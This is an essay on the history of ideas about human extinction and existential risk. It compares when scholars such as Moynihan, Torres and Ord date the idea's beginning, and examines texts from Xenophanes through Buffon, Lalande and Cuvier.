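# When did existential risk thought begin? The Enlightenment, Victorian science and 1945 compared

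## What is being dated: six parts of the idea of existential risk

An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced and defined the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). People had written about the end of humanity long before that, and in recent years a few historians and philosophers have tried to establish when they began.

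Scholars' dates for the beginning of existential risk thought differ by as much as two centuries. The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan holds that the idea of human extinction "first appeared in the eighteenth century", with the help of new sciences of the earth, of population and of probability. Émile Torres (2024), in *Human Extinction*, traces the history from the earliest Greek philosophers to the present. Torres's shorter account in Salon, *We're all gonna die!*, puts the great break in the 1850s, when physicists worked out the second law of thermodynamics and educated Europeans were losing their Christian faith. The literary scholar Tyler Austin Harper gives more weight to Charles Darwin and to the writers who applied evolution to humanity's future. The German philosopher Günther Anders holds that a new age began in 1945 with the atomic bomb, as does Toby Ord (2020) in *The Precipice*.

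Some of this disagreement is about texts, but much of it comes from the word "idea", which covers several separate thoughts that people reached in different centuries. For example, someone can believe that humanity will die out but expect it to come back, or believe that the sun will fail in ten million years but feel no duty to do anything about it.

### Extinction, existential risk and apocalypse

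Human extinction means the end of the human species while the rest of the physical world goes on. Existential risk is a wider term that covers the risk of human extinction and the risk of permanently losing most of what humanity could have become.

Bostrom arrived at the wider notion by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope is personal, local or global, and intensity is endurable or terminal. Having a car stolen is personal and endurable, while dying in a car crash is personal and terminal. Genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, because humanity can recover from it or cope with it. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom divides these disasters into four kinds, one of which is sudden extinction.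 In the other three, humans or their successors survive, at least for a time, but permanently lose most of what they could have achieved.

Ord defines existential risks more briefly, as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the obvious case, but Ord also includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia.

Neither definition equates existential risk with the death of every human, which matters for dating the idea. Bostrom's definition concerns intelligent life that began on Earth, so the replacement of humans by another intelligent species with the same prospects would not count as annihilation. Bostrom also concedes that the definition assumes existing is no worse than not existing. A follower of Arthur Schopenhauer, who argued that it would be better not to exist, could have a clear idea of human extinction and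 welcome it without having any idea of existential risk.

Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, distinguishes the oldest stories about the end of the world from extinction on two grounds. In the stories, the end carries a moral or reveals a truth, and something that matters survives it, whether in an afterlife, in the gods or in a reborn creation. Extinction has no point and leaves nobody to witness it, though the universe continues. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a companion to a podcast interview, points out that "apocalypse" comes from words for unveiling or revelation, whereas extinction would reveal nothing to anyone. Torres makes much the same distinction for Christianity in Salon. Believers expected the last days to transform humanity, but everyone would still exist, the saved in heaven and the damned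 in hell.

The contrast works well for the Last Judgment but less well for some early Greek philosophers, who described catastrophes that killed everyone and involved no judgment.

### Xenophanes and the extinction that does not last

Xenophanes of Colophon, born around 570 BCE in what is now western Turkey, was a travelling poet interested in rocks. The main report of his theory comes from Hippolytus, a Christian writer who lived some seven centuries later. Hippolytus lists the evidence in a chapter titled *Xenophanes; His Scepticism; His Notions of God and Nature* in an older English translation: shells found inland and on mountains, the prints of a fish and of seals in the quarries of Syracuse, a print in the stone of Paros, and parts of all sorts of sea animals on Malta. The Paros print is a laurel, or possibly an anchovy, in the older translation, and a coral in *A Systematic Xenophanes?*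 by the classicist J. H. Lesher (2009).

The reasoning seems to have run as follows. Sea creatures inside rock show that the rock was once mud, which formed when earth and sea mixed. The land has since dried out, but it can sink into the sea again. When it does, all humans die. Then things begin to come into being again, and the same upheaval happens in every world.

In Salon, Torres uses this theory to distinguish two kinds of extinction. In temporary extinction, which Torres calls the weak sense, humanity disappears but returns, here or elsewhere. In permanent extinction, the strong sense, it never returns. For Xenophanes, humanity is therefore bound to disappear, but never permanently. Empedocles and the Stoics held similar views. According to Moynihan, the expectation of return lasted into the Enlightenment because of the principle of plenitude, the old doctrine that every real possibility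 comes about sooner or later.

Torres goes a little beyond the evidence in the Salon essay, where humanity dies out and returns an infinite number of times, past and future. Hippolytus gives no number and does not mention humans when he writes that generation begins again. Both additions are reasonable, though. Diogenes Laertius, in the ancient collection of philosophers' lives *Vitae philosophorum*, credits Xenophanes with an unlimited number of worlds that do not overlap in time (the words "in time" were inserted in the English version). And if all humans perish in every world, every world must have had humans.

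### Six questions for any text

Six questions pull apart the thoughts that the modern idea of existential risk combines.

1. Is extinction conceivable? The writer can describe a world with no humans in it and does not take the description for nonsense.
2. Is it permanent? Humanity never comes back, on Earth or on any other planet.
3. Does it have a cause that scientists accept? Torres's comparison is with unicorns: no law of biology rules them out, yet nobody expects to ride one. In the same way a person may grant that humanity could die out in principle and see nothing in the world that would do it.
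4. Could humans cause it? The word for this is omnicide, the killing of all humans by human action.
5. Could it be near? Near means within the lifetime of people now alive or of their grandchildren, as against millions of years away.
6. Is it a preventable loss that matters morally? People must be able to do something about it, and its badness must go beyond the deaths of those alive at the time, to take in the future that would never happen.

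Only some of these parts belong to the definition of existential risk. Human causes and nearness explain why people worry, but the definition doesn't require them. An asteroid on course for Earth would be an existential risk even though humans didn't cause it, and so would a danger that took a thousand years to arrive. A historian who requires all six parts will therefore date the idea late, while one who requires only conceivability could date it to the sixth century BCE.

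Xenophanes is a good test case. He could conceive of human extinction, since in his account all humans die while the mud and the sea remain. His flood is not an apocalypse, because it has physical causes and no moral purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xenophanes* points out that no controlling intelligence steers his universe toward a best result. The extinction is not permanent, however, because the land dries out and life begins again.

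Xenophanes only partly meets the requirement of an accepted cause. Earlier thinkers had already speculated that the earth was once mud, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xenophanes* identifies his use of fossils to support that conclusion as the new element. But his physical theory had little effect on later thinkers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Plato and Aristotle seem to have ignored it or thought it unimportant. They wanted a cosmos with a purpose, which his lacked.

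Humans play no part in causing the flood. The surviving reports don't date the next one, so we can't tell whether it is near. The flood is also not a preventable loss, for two reasons. First, people can't stop land and sea from taking turns, and Diogenes Laertius reports that Xenophanes was the first to declare that everything that comes into being must perish. Second, humanity returns after the flood, so its future is interrupted but not lost. Of the six parts of the idea, the flood clearly meets one, partly meets another and fails three, while the reports leave the remaining one open.

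### What a date can mark

The date also depends on the event chosen, and this dispute involves four kinds: someone first states an idea, experts come to accept it, the wider public starts to worry, or the danger itself changes. These events can be centuries apart, as they are for comets and asteroids.

In the decades around 1700, the astronomer Edmond Halley suggested that the shock of a comet could destroy every living thing, although, as Moynihan notes, he took it for granted that humanity would reappear. In 1773 Joseph Lalande calculated how likely a comet was to hit the Earth. From the 1830s, in Moynihan's timeline, scientists distrusted explanations by catastrophe for more than a century. Opinion changed again after 1980, when a group of scientists proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Ten years later, the discovery of a crater of the right age in Mexico persuaded most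 of the doubters. The public came to accept the danger in the 1990s, partly through the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*. The danger itself stayed the same while opinion changed. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every half a million years.

Nuclear weapons changed the danger itself, and Ord's date refers to that change. Ord calls the present period of heightened risk the Precipice, and dates its start to the first atomic test, on 16 July 1945, "because of the risk nuclear weapons pose to our survival". The date would be the same even if nobody in 1945 had thought about extinction.

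The date depends slightly, however, on what "danger" means. Some of the bomb's designers had feared since 1942 that an atomic explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the oceans, according to The Irish Times's review of Ord's book. Bostrom counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because of that fear, though he adds that such a fire was physically impossible. In his view, a risk exists whenever the best available knowledge leaves some probability of disaster. A historian who counts only disasters that could really have happened would choose a date in the following years, when the United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals.

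Moynihan's eighteenth-century date for the idea of human extinction is compatible with Ord's 1945 date for the danger, because people understood that humanity could die out long before they had the means to bring it about. In *X-Risk*, Moynihan maintains that worry about extinction is older than the atomic age. Moynihan's timeline also has nuclear weapons making extinction a matter of policy from about 1950.

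Moynihan and Torres are harder to reconcile. Torres writes in Salon that the idea of permanent extinction entered Western thought only in the nineteenth century. Moynihan reports that the French philosopher Baron d'Holbach wrote in the 1770s that our species would disappear irreversibly if the Earth were destroyed. If both are claims about who first stated that extinction would be permanent, one of them is wrong, and checking the texts can settle which. If Torres means when educated people in general began to think so, both may be right.

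### Reading later ideas into earlier texts

Settling such questions from texts is harder than it sounds, because a reader who knows the modern idea will tend to see it everywhere. *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), by the historian Quentin Skinner, is the classic statement of the problem. Skinner argues that historians who expect to find a doctrine in a text usually find one, and he calls the result mythology. They turn scattered remarks into a theory of a subject the author never had in view, or treat an early work as an anticipation of a later one. Part of Skinner's remedy is that historians should not describe people's actions in a way those people could not have recognised as a description of what they were doing.

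By that rule, it is fair to write that Xenophanes taught that all people perish when the land turns to mud, but less fair to say he formulated the weak sense of human extinction, since he had no strong sense to contrast it with.

The older translation of Hippolytus shows, in a small way, how expectations can change a text. In the Greek, the verb for the death of all humans is in the present tense, which makes the flood a recurring event that will happen again. The English has "all men had perished", and a footnote to *Xenophanes; His Scepticism; His Notions of God and Nature* explains that the verb "obviously requires a past tense". The change turns a recurring threat to humanity into a single disaster long ago, rather like Noah's flood. The chapter heading also says that Xenophanes "Believes in a Flood", in the singular.

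Lesher warns of a subtler mistake, which Richard Robinson named "misinterpretation by inference". The mistake is to conclude that an author believed *q* because he believed *p* and *p* implies *q*. People overlook much of what their beliefs imply. Xenophanes's theory implies that every Greek city and every line of Homer will one day be mud, but we can't tell from the reports whether he ever drew that conclusion, let alone minded it. Lesher reasonably adds that Xenophanes knew his own thoughts far better than any modern reader does, and is unlikely to have missed everything that followed from them.

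Skinner's approach has opponents, but even one critique of it, *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism*, describes it as highly influential. The most awkward part of it for this subject is Skinner's claim that there are no perennial problems in philosophy. If he is right, no single idea of human extinction runs from Xenophanes to Ord, and the six questions are modern ones that Xenophanes never asked. That much is true of the questions, but a modern question distorts an old text mainly when the reader also supplies the answer. For Xenophanes most of the answers were no, and those are the useful ones because they show how far he was from anything Bostrom or Ord would recognise.

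## The case for the Enlightenment

Xenophanes assumed that people would come back after the flood. Moynihan holds that almost every Western thinker before the eighteenth century assumed something similar, and that this kept them from conceiving of existential risk. The argument has four premises. Moynihan (2020) sets it out briefly in *Existential risk and human extinction* and at length in the book *X-Risk*, published the same year.

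1. Until about 1700, Western thinkers took moral value to be indestructible. By the principle of plenitude, whatever nature loses will return some day or already exists somewhere else.
2. People who believe this cannot regard human extinction as permanent, or as a loss they have a duty to prevent.
3. In the eighteenth century three new sciences, of the Earth, of populations and of probability, took away the reasons for believing it.
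4. Immanuel Kant separated what is from what ought to be. Nature supplies no values of its own, so value lasts only as long as there are rational beings to hold it, and keeping it in the world becomes their job.

Moynihan concludes that existential risk is an Enlightenment idea, and that the people who study such risks today are continuing an Enlightenment project.

### Plenitude and indestructible value

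Moynihan distinguishes three versions of plenitude in the 80,000 Hours interview *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*. In the weakest, whatever can happen will happen. In a stronger version, it will happen reliably and repeatedly. In the strongest, everything that can happen is happening now and always will be.

The doctrine sounds odd today because we usually call a thing possible if its description contains no contradiction, even if it never happens. In Moynihan's account, ancient philosophers called a thing possible if it happens at some time, so they considered it a contradiction to say that something could happen but never does.

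The argument against permanent extinction is that humans exist now, so they are possible, and whatever is possible happens again and again. So however long the world goes without humans, they will return.

The second step needs the repeating version of plenitude. The weakest version requires only that humans exist at some time, which they already do, so it allows them to vanish for good afterwards. If permanent extinction is possible, the weakest version even guarantees that it will happen. In an essay for the magazine *TANK*, Moynihan argues that if every possibility comes about, nothing that has come about can permanently return to being merely possible. He doesn't address the difference between the two versions, and his conclusion doesn't follow without the extra assumption of repetition.

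Moynihan reconstructs the reasoning behind a remark in *De Caelo*, in which Aristotle relied on the assumption that the past is eternal. If a species could die out and never return, it would already have done so in that endless time. The world is still full of species, so they must be imperishable. Geologists later attacked the idea of an eternal past.

If everything worth having eventually returns, then value is indestructible, and nothing anyone does can change the total. Aristotle thought that people had probably perfected and lost each art and science infinitely many times. Augustine allowed that created beings could become better or worse, but he thought that the good as a whole only seems to vary because our view is narrow. Ord pointed out to Moynihan that "indestructible" captures only half of this outlook, which also rules out adding to the world's value. Moynihan has since tried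 out "invariable value" instead.

Copernican astronomy extended the idea of plenitude to other worlds. If the stars were suns, writers reasoned, they presumably had planets, and those planets presumably had people. When observers in the early 1600s noticed sunspots and began to suspect that suns die, writers answered that new suns replace them. The French author Bernard de Fontenelle argued in 1686 that new stars are born where old ones disappear, and concluded that no species could truly die out. On this view, the universe would be as full of people as before if the Earth perished.

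Moynihan's best evidence is Lucretius, the Roman poet and materialist. Lucretius wrote that the world was ageing and would one day fall apart, and modern readers have taken him for a forerunner of existential risk thought. But he also wrote that nothing in nature is the only one of its kind, and that other worlds have peoples of their own. Moynihan calls such passages "false friends", after words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning. Lucretius also leads Moynihan to think that losing religious belief was not enough by itself to produce the idea of extinction.

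The evidence is thinner for writers who never stated the doctrine of plenitude. Moynihan concedes that Plato never explicitly commits himself to it, and infers it from remarks such as Plato's statement that the maker of the world did not begrudge it anything. He also holds that everyone was tacitly committed to plenitude until philosophers invented another way of thinking about possibility. This comes close to crediting people with whatever their assumptions imply, a mistake Lesher warned of in the case of Xenophanes. A farmer in 1400 may have had no opinion on whether humanity would return. Moynihan himself distinguishes the unthought from the unthinkable, and people's silence about an idea is evidence only that they hadn't thought of it, not that they couldn't have.

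The other way of thinking about possibility also arrived long before 1700. Medieval theologians wanted to say that God had been free to make a different world, so they needed possibilities that never come about. Moynihan credits the Persian theologian al-Ghazali with the crucial step around 1100, and credits thinkers some two centuries later, such as William of Ockham, with the first thought experiments about a world without human minds. These later thinkers were sure God would never make such a world, but they could describe it. The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Before 1700, educated Europeans could conceive of a world without people, but hardly any of them expected one to come about and stay that way.

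Even the weaker form covers only the West. Moynihan mentions a reading of Aztec myth in which the present universe, the fifth, is the last and will survive only as long as people make sacrifices to the gods. That ending would be both final and preventable, but it differs from human extinction because the whole universe would end too.

### What the three sciences contributed

For centuries scholars had explained fossils without concluding that species had died out. Some took them for minerals that resembled animals. Around 1700 the English naturalist John Ray accepted that unfamiliar fossil shells came from real creatures, but suggested that they still lived in waters nobody had searched. This explanation was harder to apply to the mammoth and mastodon bones that people were digging up in Siberia and America, although Thomas Jefferson was still confident in the 1790s that mammoths roamed the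 unexplored parts of North America. In that decade Georges Cuvier persuaded his colleagues that whole species had disappeared.

The bones were evidence that species vanish, which plenitude had always allowed, but Moynihan's argument also requires that vanished species can't come back. Charles Lyell, the most influential British geologist of the next generation, thought they could. He believed that every loss in the Earth's history must balance a gain at some other time, and expected the iguanodon and the ichthyosaur to reappear when conditions suited them again. Moynihan tells this story in 80,000 Hours as an example of how a respectable preference for simple explanations led scientists astray. It also shows that the new geology could be used as a fresh argument for the old belief that lost species would return. As late as the 1890s, the palaeontologist Louis Dollo was still arguing that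 evolution doesn't run backwards, and *X-Risk* relies on his law to establish that extinction is irreversible.

Geologists did more damage to plenitude when they found that the Earth had once had no complex life. If life had a beginning here, the past had not been long enough for everything to happen, and Aristotle's argument failed. This idea gained acceptance slowly from about 1800, and it applied only to Earth. Moynihan reports that people continued to look to other planets for the guarantee plenitude had offered until late in the nineteenth century.

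The science of population, then called political arithmetic, added less. Its practitioners taught Europeans to think of humanity as a single total, and by 1721 Montesquieu could imagine that total dwindling away through infertility. The Greeks had already imagined floods and fires killing everyone, and needed no population figures to do so. But a population can also die out gradually, if births fall short of deaths for long enough.

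Probability mattered because extinction has no precedent. If the probability of an event is the frequency with which it has happened, human extinction gets a probability of zero, and no human will ever be in a position to correct the figure. The English minister Thomas Bayes, in an essay published in 1763, offered a way to reason about chances before any trials. As Hear This Idea explains, his work led to a broader view on which a probability is a degree of belief. A person can hold it in advance and revise it as evidence comes in. In modern notation, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

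P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the degree of belief in H before seeing the evidence E, and P(H | E) is the degree of belief after seeing it. Belief in H rises if the evidence is more likely when H is true than when it is false, and falls if the evidence is less likely.

A simple case shows the difference. Suppose that every century carries the same unknown chance p of a catastrophe that would end humanity, that at the outset every value of p between 0 and 1 seems equally plausible, and that n centuries have passed safely. Weighting each value of p by how well it predicts the safe record gives the chance for the next century:

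∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 2)

After 3,000 centuries of survival, roughly the age of our species, the estimated chance of extinction in the next century is about 1 in 3,000, even though the observed frequency is 0. A different starting assumption would change the estimate, and survival is biased evidence because only survivors can look back on it. But people can now argue about the number. Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10 for an existential catastrophe from unaligned artificial intelligence in the next hundred years is a degree of belief of this kind.

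But hardly anyone in the eighteenth century used Bayes in this way. By Moynihan's own timeline, statisticians accepted Bayesian methods in general only in the 1980s. Bayes was not always necessary either, because someone who knows the paths of the Earth and a comet can calculate the odds of a collision without waiting for one to happen, much as a gambler calculates odds from the faces of a die.

### Kant and the value that people make

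Moynihan (2019), in *The intellectual discovery of human extinction*, the doctoral thesis behind the book, argues that scientific breakthroughs alone could not have produced the idea of existential risk. A person could accept that species vanish and comets strike, and still believe that the universe would make up for the loss. Buffon, for example, thought it "more worthy" to suppose that there were rational beings everywhere than that the universe was empty apart from the Earth. He was treating a reason to want something to be true as a reason to believe it.

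Moynihan sees Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) as the culmination of the attack on this habit. Liking the thought that nothing valuable is ever lost for good is no evidence that it is true. Kant later wrote that nothing remains but "the value which we ourselves give our life". If so, a world without anyone to give value has none. Moynihan concludes that a rational being who understands this must care whether rational beings survive. Kant himself worried that some catastrophe might push the human species aside, and he wrote that without humans the whole of creation would be a mere waste.

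Yet in the same *Critique* Kant said he was "ready to bet the whole of my earthly goods" that at least one of the planets we can see is inhabited. Hear This Idea quotes this as evidence that belief in a universe full of value was still alive, which is awkward for an argument that credits Kant with ending it. Moynihan can fairly answer that his claim concerns the presumption that other planets must have people, and that Kant, by offering a bet, admits he could be wrong. Kant's belief was very strong, but he treated the question as open, whereas Fontenelle had treated it as settled.

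The answer makes Kant consistent but somewhat weakens the argument. If Kant expected to win his bet, he expected rational beings to outlast humanity somewhere, so human extinction would not leave creation without a purpose. His remark about the waste also comes from a part of the *Critique of Judgement* in which he argues from morality to belief in God, so he had not given up every outside guarantee. And David Hume had separated "is" from "ought" about forty years before Kant did.

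Even if we make our own values, we need not want humanity to survive. In the 1790s the Marquis de Sade agreed that nature would not miss us, and recommended "the total extinction of humankind". Moynihan, in *Cosmic Fichteanism vs Cosmic Sadism*, replies that Sade inverted plenitude without escaping it, because he still took his orders from nature, though he now believed that nature wanted waste. This reply works against Sade, who appealed to nature's wishes, but not against a pessimist who decides by purely human standards that people suffer so much that the species should end.

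### When did the guarantee go?

Much of Moynihan's evidence concerns the conditions for having the idea of existential risk rather than the idea itself. His timeline includes the arrival of Hindu-Arabic numerals in Europe around 1200, because people later needed them to calculate long spans of time. Including them is reasonable, but nobody would date existential risk thought to their arrival. The same applies to the concept of logical possibility and to Bayes's work on probability.

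It therefore matters when somebody put the conditions together, and Moynihan's own account places this after the Enlightenment. The timeline describes 1600 to 1800 as marked by an inability to recognise what was at stake, and dates a clearer view of extinction as a moral tragedy from the 1810s. In the 1840s the popular science writer Robert Chambers still held that the purpose of life was to fill every vacant space with some creature capable of enjoyment. Moynihan's essay in *TANK* places the end of any serious belief in indestructible good even later, after 1865, when the physicist Rudolf Clausius introduced entropy and concluded that the universe does not run in endless cycles. The earliest explicit statement in the essay that allowing extinction would be among the worst of crimes is by the moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in 1874.

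Moynihan is therefore much closer to Torres than the dates they give suggest. Torres writes in Salon that about two centuries ago nearly everyone in the West still thought humanity was indestructible. That claim allows for a few eighteenth-century exceptions, such as d'Holbach.

Moynihan could reply that he is dating the start of a process. *The End of Us* (2020), an extract from his writing published by RealClearBooks, describes concern about extinction as part of a project that people began in the Enlightenment and have not finished. On that reading, the third premise is only that people now had to argue for plenitude, which previously had no serious alternative. This is much easier to defend. But the start of a process is harder to date than a completed idea, and someone who prefers al-Ghazali's theory of possibility as the starting point is not obviously wrong. The best argument for the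 eighteenth century is that several of the conditions were by then in place at once.

Moynihan has also said what would refute him. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, asked what would shake his confidence in evolution, is supposed to have answered "a Precambrian rabbit", meaning a fossil hundreds of millions of years too old. Moynihan's equivalent is a writer from 300 BCE with anything as insightful or detailed to say about humanity's future as Ord. He admits that this sets the goalposts very wide. Nobody in 1790 would pass either, so the test separates the present from both antiquity and the Enlightenment.

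### Was extinction discovered?

The introduction to *X-Risk* compares human extinction to general relativity and gender equality, ideas that Moynihan says people had to discover before they could debate them. He chose the word "discover" deliberately. At university he had met a style of history that tries to undermine our moral beliefs by tracing them to accidents and irrational motives, and he told Hear This Idea that he wanted to counter it with cases of clear progress. He also could not find a book on the history of human extinction, although there were hundreds on the apocalypse.

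A history written to show progress can easily present the past as leading to the historian's own views. In *Elites Against Extinction*, Harper (2021) complains that *X-Risk* presents the discovery as the ultimate triumph of Enlightenment rationalism. He calls the book "wildly Panglossian", after Voltaire's incurable optimist Dr Pangloss, and says it leaves out eugenics.

One passage in *X-Risk* does look like what Skinner called mythology. Anton Wilhelm Amo, a philosopher born in what is now Ghana and trafficked to Europe as a small child, wrote in 1738 that all human learning aims at self-preservation and perfection, for people individually and collectively. Moynihan reads this as clearly distinguishing the mere survival of our species from its flourishing. Amo's words allow that reading, but he was describing the purpose of learning, and the lines Moynihan quotes don't mention extinction.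 A reader who didn't already know the work of Bostrom and Ord would probably not interpret the passage this way.

Still, "discovered" is the right word for part of the story, because mammoths had died out whether or not Jefferson believed it. Moynihan's history is also less a story of steady progress than Harper's description suggests. Lyell restored the guarantee in a scientific form, and Darwin, who followed him, denied that mass extinctions had ever happened. Moynihan spends a good deal of time on these setbacks.

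But relativity and gender equality are different sorts of discovery, and the duty to prevent extinction belongs with gender equality. Moynihan thinks there has been moral progress too. He cites Alexander Pope, who thought it a mercy that we don't know when the Earth will be destroyed, and compared us to a lamb licking the hand of the man about to kill it. He also cites the theologian William Paley, who around 1800 defended mice and mosquitoes on the grounds that they keep up the amount of sentient life where people are absent. Few would say such things now. But Pope and Paley both relied on a belief about how the universe is arranged, and their consolations failed once that belief was abandoned. Correcting the belief removed a reason for not worrying but, as Sade's case shows, did not establish a duty to prevent extinction. Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that readers should distrust intellectual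 history about as much as they distrust moral philosophy.

He nonetheless writes in the RealClearBooks extract that the story of how we came to care about extinction helps to establish why we must continue to care. Kritika Maheshwari, who reviewed *X-Risk* in 2022, praises the book for beginning a Kantian ethics of extinction in a field where most arguments are based on consequences. But Maheshwari distinguishes explaining our concern from justifying it, and raises cases that the history can't settle. Suppose that humanity could survive only by destroying all non-rational life on Earth. If only rational nature has unconditional value, that might be acceptable, yet many people would find it abhorrent. Or suppose that some people had to sacrifice themselves so that the rest could live. Kant's ethics includes duties to oneself, but it is unclear how they would apply to a whole species.

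Maheshwari's hardest question is whether Kant's duty to respect the autonomy of persons extends to people who do not yet exist. The answer is uncertain. Most modern arguments against extinction count the future people who would never be born, so if Kant's moral community excludes them, the concern for a lost future in existential risk thought must come from somewhere else, judging by Moynihan's own evidence most likely from Sidgwick's utilitarianism.

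## What writers from 1721 to 1844 said about human extinction

By 1874, when Sidgwick called it a crime to let humanity die out, people had been writing about human extinction for about 150 years. Moynihan treats many of the earlier texts as the beginnings of existential risk thought, while Torres regards most of them as speculation that hardly anyone believed. They also disagree about whether any author before 1800 thought that humanity would disappear for good.

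### Montesquieu's empty Earth

In Montesquieu's novel *Persian Letters* (1721), the characters discuss why the world has fewer people than it did in antiquity. One of them has calculated the decline and warns that "within ten centuries the earth will be nothing but an uninhabited desert". Moynihan, in *The Classification of Humankind, and the Birth of Population Science*, describes the novel as one of the first texts to mention human extinction as a plausible natural event.

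The causes in the novel are mostly human, though. According to *Demografia według Pana de Montesquieu* (Porada, 2013), the Persians blame slavery, harems and the ban on divorce, and their whole discussion is a disguised attack on absolute monarchy in France. If bad institutions are emptying the world, better ones could fill it again. So a text from 1721 already contains, in a rough form, both a human cause of extinction and a way to prevent it. The cause is people having too few children rather than killing each other, so it is not omnicide.

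It is hard to tell how seriously Montesquieu meant the forecast, since a satirist who wants to blame a king has a reason to exaggerate. His premise was also false, because the world's population was growing. Hume answered him in an essay of 1752, and Moynihan credits Hume with declaring there that our species will die out like all the others. Hume wrote that "man, equally with every animal and vegetable, will partake" in the infancy, youth, manhood and old age of the world. A reader can easily infer extinction from this, but Hume does not state it.

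### Did d'Holbach or Buffon think extinction would be permanent?

Moynihan credits d'Holbach more plainly than any other eighteenth-century author with the idea of permanent extinction. In Moynihan's summary, d'Holbach wrote in *The System of Nature* (1770) that our species would irreversibly disappear if the Earth were destroyed.

D'Holbach is more cautious in the book. He argues that living things survive only where their surroundings suit them. A man dies in water and a fish in air, and a man would freeze on Saturn and die of heat on Mercury. He concludes that humans are a product of this planet in its present position. If the Earth moved, the species would "either be changed or will be obliged to disappear", and new beings suited to the new conditions would take over. He asks whether the man, the horse, the fish and the bird are so necessary to Nature that it couldn't go on without them,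 and he mocks people who think their species is exempt from the law that everything changes.

So the danger he describes is that the Earth would be displaced, not destroyed, and he offers the argument as a conjecture. He tells opponents who believe humans are eternal that he won't argue with them, because the rest of his philosophy doesn't depend on the question.

D'Holbach also doesn't say whether humans would come back. Moynihan supplied the word "irreversibly", and used "permanently" when he made the same claim in The Conversation's *The end of the world*. D'Holbach's theory could support either answer. He doubted that other planets have inhabitants who resemble us, so he could not expect humanity to carry on elsewhere. But he also thought humans were probably a necessary result of the Earth in its present position, which suggests that they would appear again if the Earth ever moved back.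 He neither draws that conclusion nor rules it out, and drawing it for him would be the mistake Lesher warned against. D'Holbach clearly stated that humanity can disappear, but he is not good evidence that anyone thought the disappearance would be permanent.

Buffon is better evidence, because in his theory the Earth changes in only one direction. He held that the planet began as a molten ball torn from the Sun and has been cooling ever since. To estimate how long this takes, he had ten wrought-iron balls made, from half an inch to five inches across, and heated them until white-hot. He timed how long each took to become cool enough to hold and to reach the temperature of its surroundings. Larger balls took longer, and he extrapolated from the trend to a ball the size of the Earth.

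Buffon published an age for the Earth of about 75,000 years. Zalasiewicz reports in *Buffon the geologist* that Buffon's notebooks show he privately thought three million years might be nearer the truth. By his published figures, the same method gave living things roughly another 93,000 years before the Earth became too cold for them. He set all this out in *Époques de la nature*. Some copies are dated 1778, but the book went on sale in April 1779, according to BRANCH's *Époques de la nature*.

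In 1756 Buffon had imagined another creature taking our place if the human species were "annihilated", according to RealClearBooks. He still saw the Earth's history as a cycle then. On the frozen Earth he predicted in 1778, nothing would be left to replace us, and the cold would never end because the planet had no source of new heat. His theory thus directly predicts that human extinction would be permanent, whereas d'Holbach's readers have to infer this from a remote assumption.

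Buffon thought there were rational beings on other planets, so he didn't expect the universe to lose everything of value. But those beings would not be humans returning. He therefore described the permanent end of the human species in the eighteenth century, and Torres's claim in Salon that the idea made its debut in the nineteenth is wrong by at least twenty years. Torres could defend the claim by pointing out that the essay also describes extinction as "disappearing entirely from the universe". If rational life anywhere counts as a continuation of ours, Buffon did not describe extinction in that strict sense. But that reading is strained, because Torres uses the phrase to compare us to the dodo.

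Buffon also thought that people were warming the climate of the places where they settled, and he welcomed this as their proper function on a cooling planet. His theory implied that this warming could only postpone the end, but he was hopeful about the long time remaining and expected humanity to become more peaceful and more productive. In the 1720s, according to The Conversation, the French diplomat Benoît de Maillet had already suggested vast engineering works to protect the Earth from a collapse of its climate.

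### Comets and the Paris alarm of 1773

In the spring of 1773 a rumour went round Paris that a comet was about to hit the Earth and end the world. It began with the title of a paper Lalande was due to read to the Academy of Sciences, on comets that can come near the Earth. He did not read the paper at that session.

Lalande had stated only that a collision was possible. According to Moynihan, he put the chance of one at 1 in 76,000 even if a comet's path crossed the Earth's. That is close to the fraction of its orbit that the Earth occupies at any moment, which is about 1 in 74,000 (12,700 kilometres out of 940 million). Lalande's figure doesn't include the chance that a comet on such a path appears, so the danger in any given year was far smaller.

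The historian of science Ampollini (2018) has studied how the alarm spread. Parisians heard that a collision was possible and took this to mean it was likely, even imminent. The scholars who tried to calm them began to ask why. They noticed that astronomers and the public understood "not impossible" differently, that people respond more to the size of a disaster than to its probability, and that a calculated number can make a remote danger feel real. Ampollini thinks this was one of the first times, if not the first, that French scholars discussed how to communicate risk.

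The episode shows that a large public could fear a global disaster within their own lifetimes, and that a scientific paper could set off that fear. It is weaker evidence for the history of ideas about human extinction than it looks, because the Parisians feared the end of the world, which for a Christian is not the end of humanity. Lalande also calculated only the odds of a collision, not the odds that it would kill everyone.

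Laplace, writing in 1796, added that a small chance does not stay small if you wait long enough. If p is the chance of a collision in one century, the chance of at least one collision in n centuries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In 1810 the German astronomer Wilhelm Olbers estimated that a comet hits the Earth about once every 220 million years. The chance of a collision in any given century is then about 1 in 2.2 million, but over 220 million years the chance of at least one rises to about 63 per cent. By this reasoning, a species that survives long enough should expect a comet to hit eventually. Moynihan reports that Laplace nevertheless remained confident that civilisation would emerge again after a collision.

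### What the bones proved, and what Sade didn't need them for

In 1796 Cuvier compared the jaws and teeth of mammoths with those of living elephants, and argued that the mammoth was a different species which no longer existed. By 1800 he had identified 23 extinct species. Buffon had already listed ammonites, belemnites and a giant tusked animal from North America among vanished creatures, as Zalasiewicz points out, but Cuvier made the case well enough for other naturalists to accept it.

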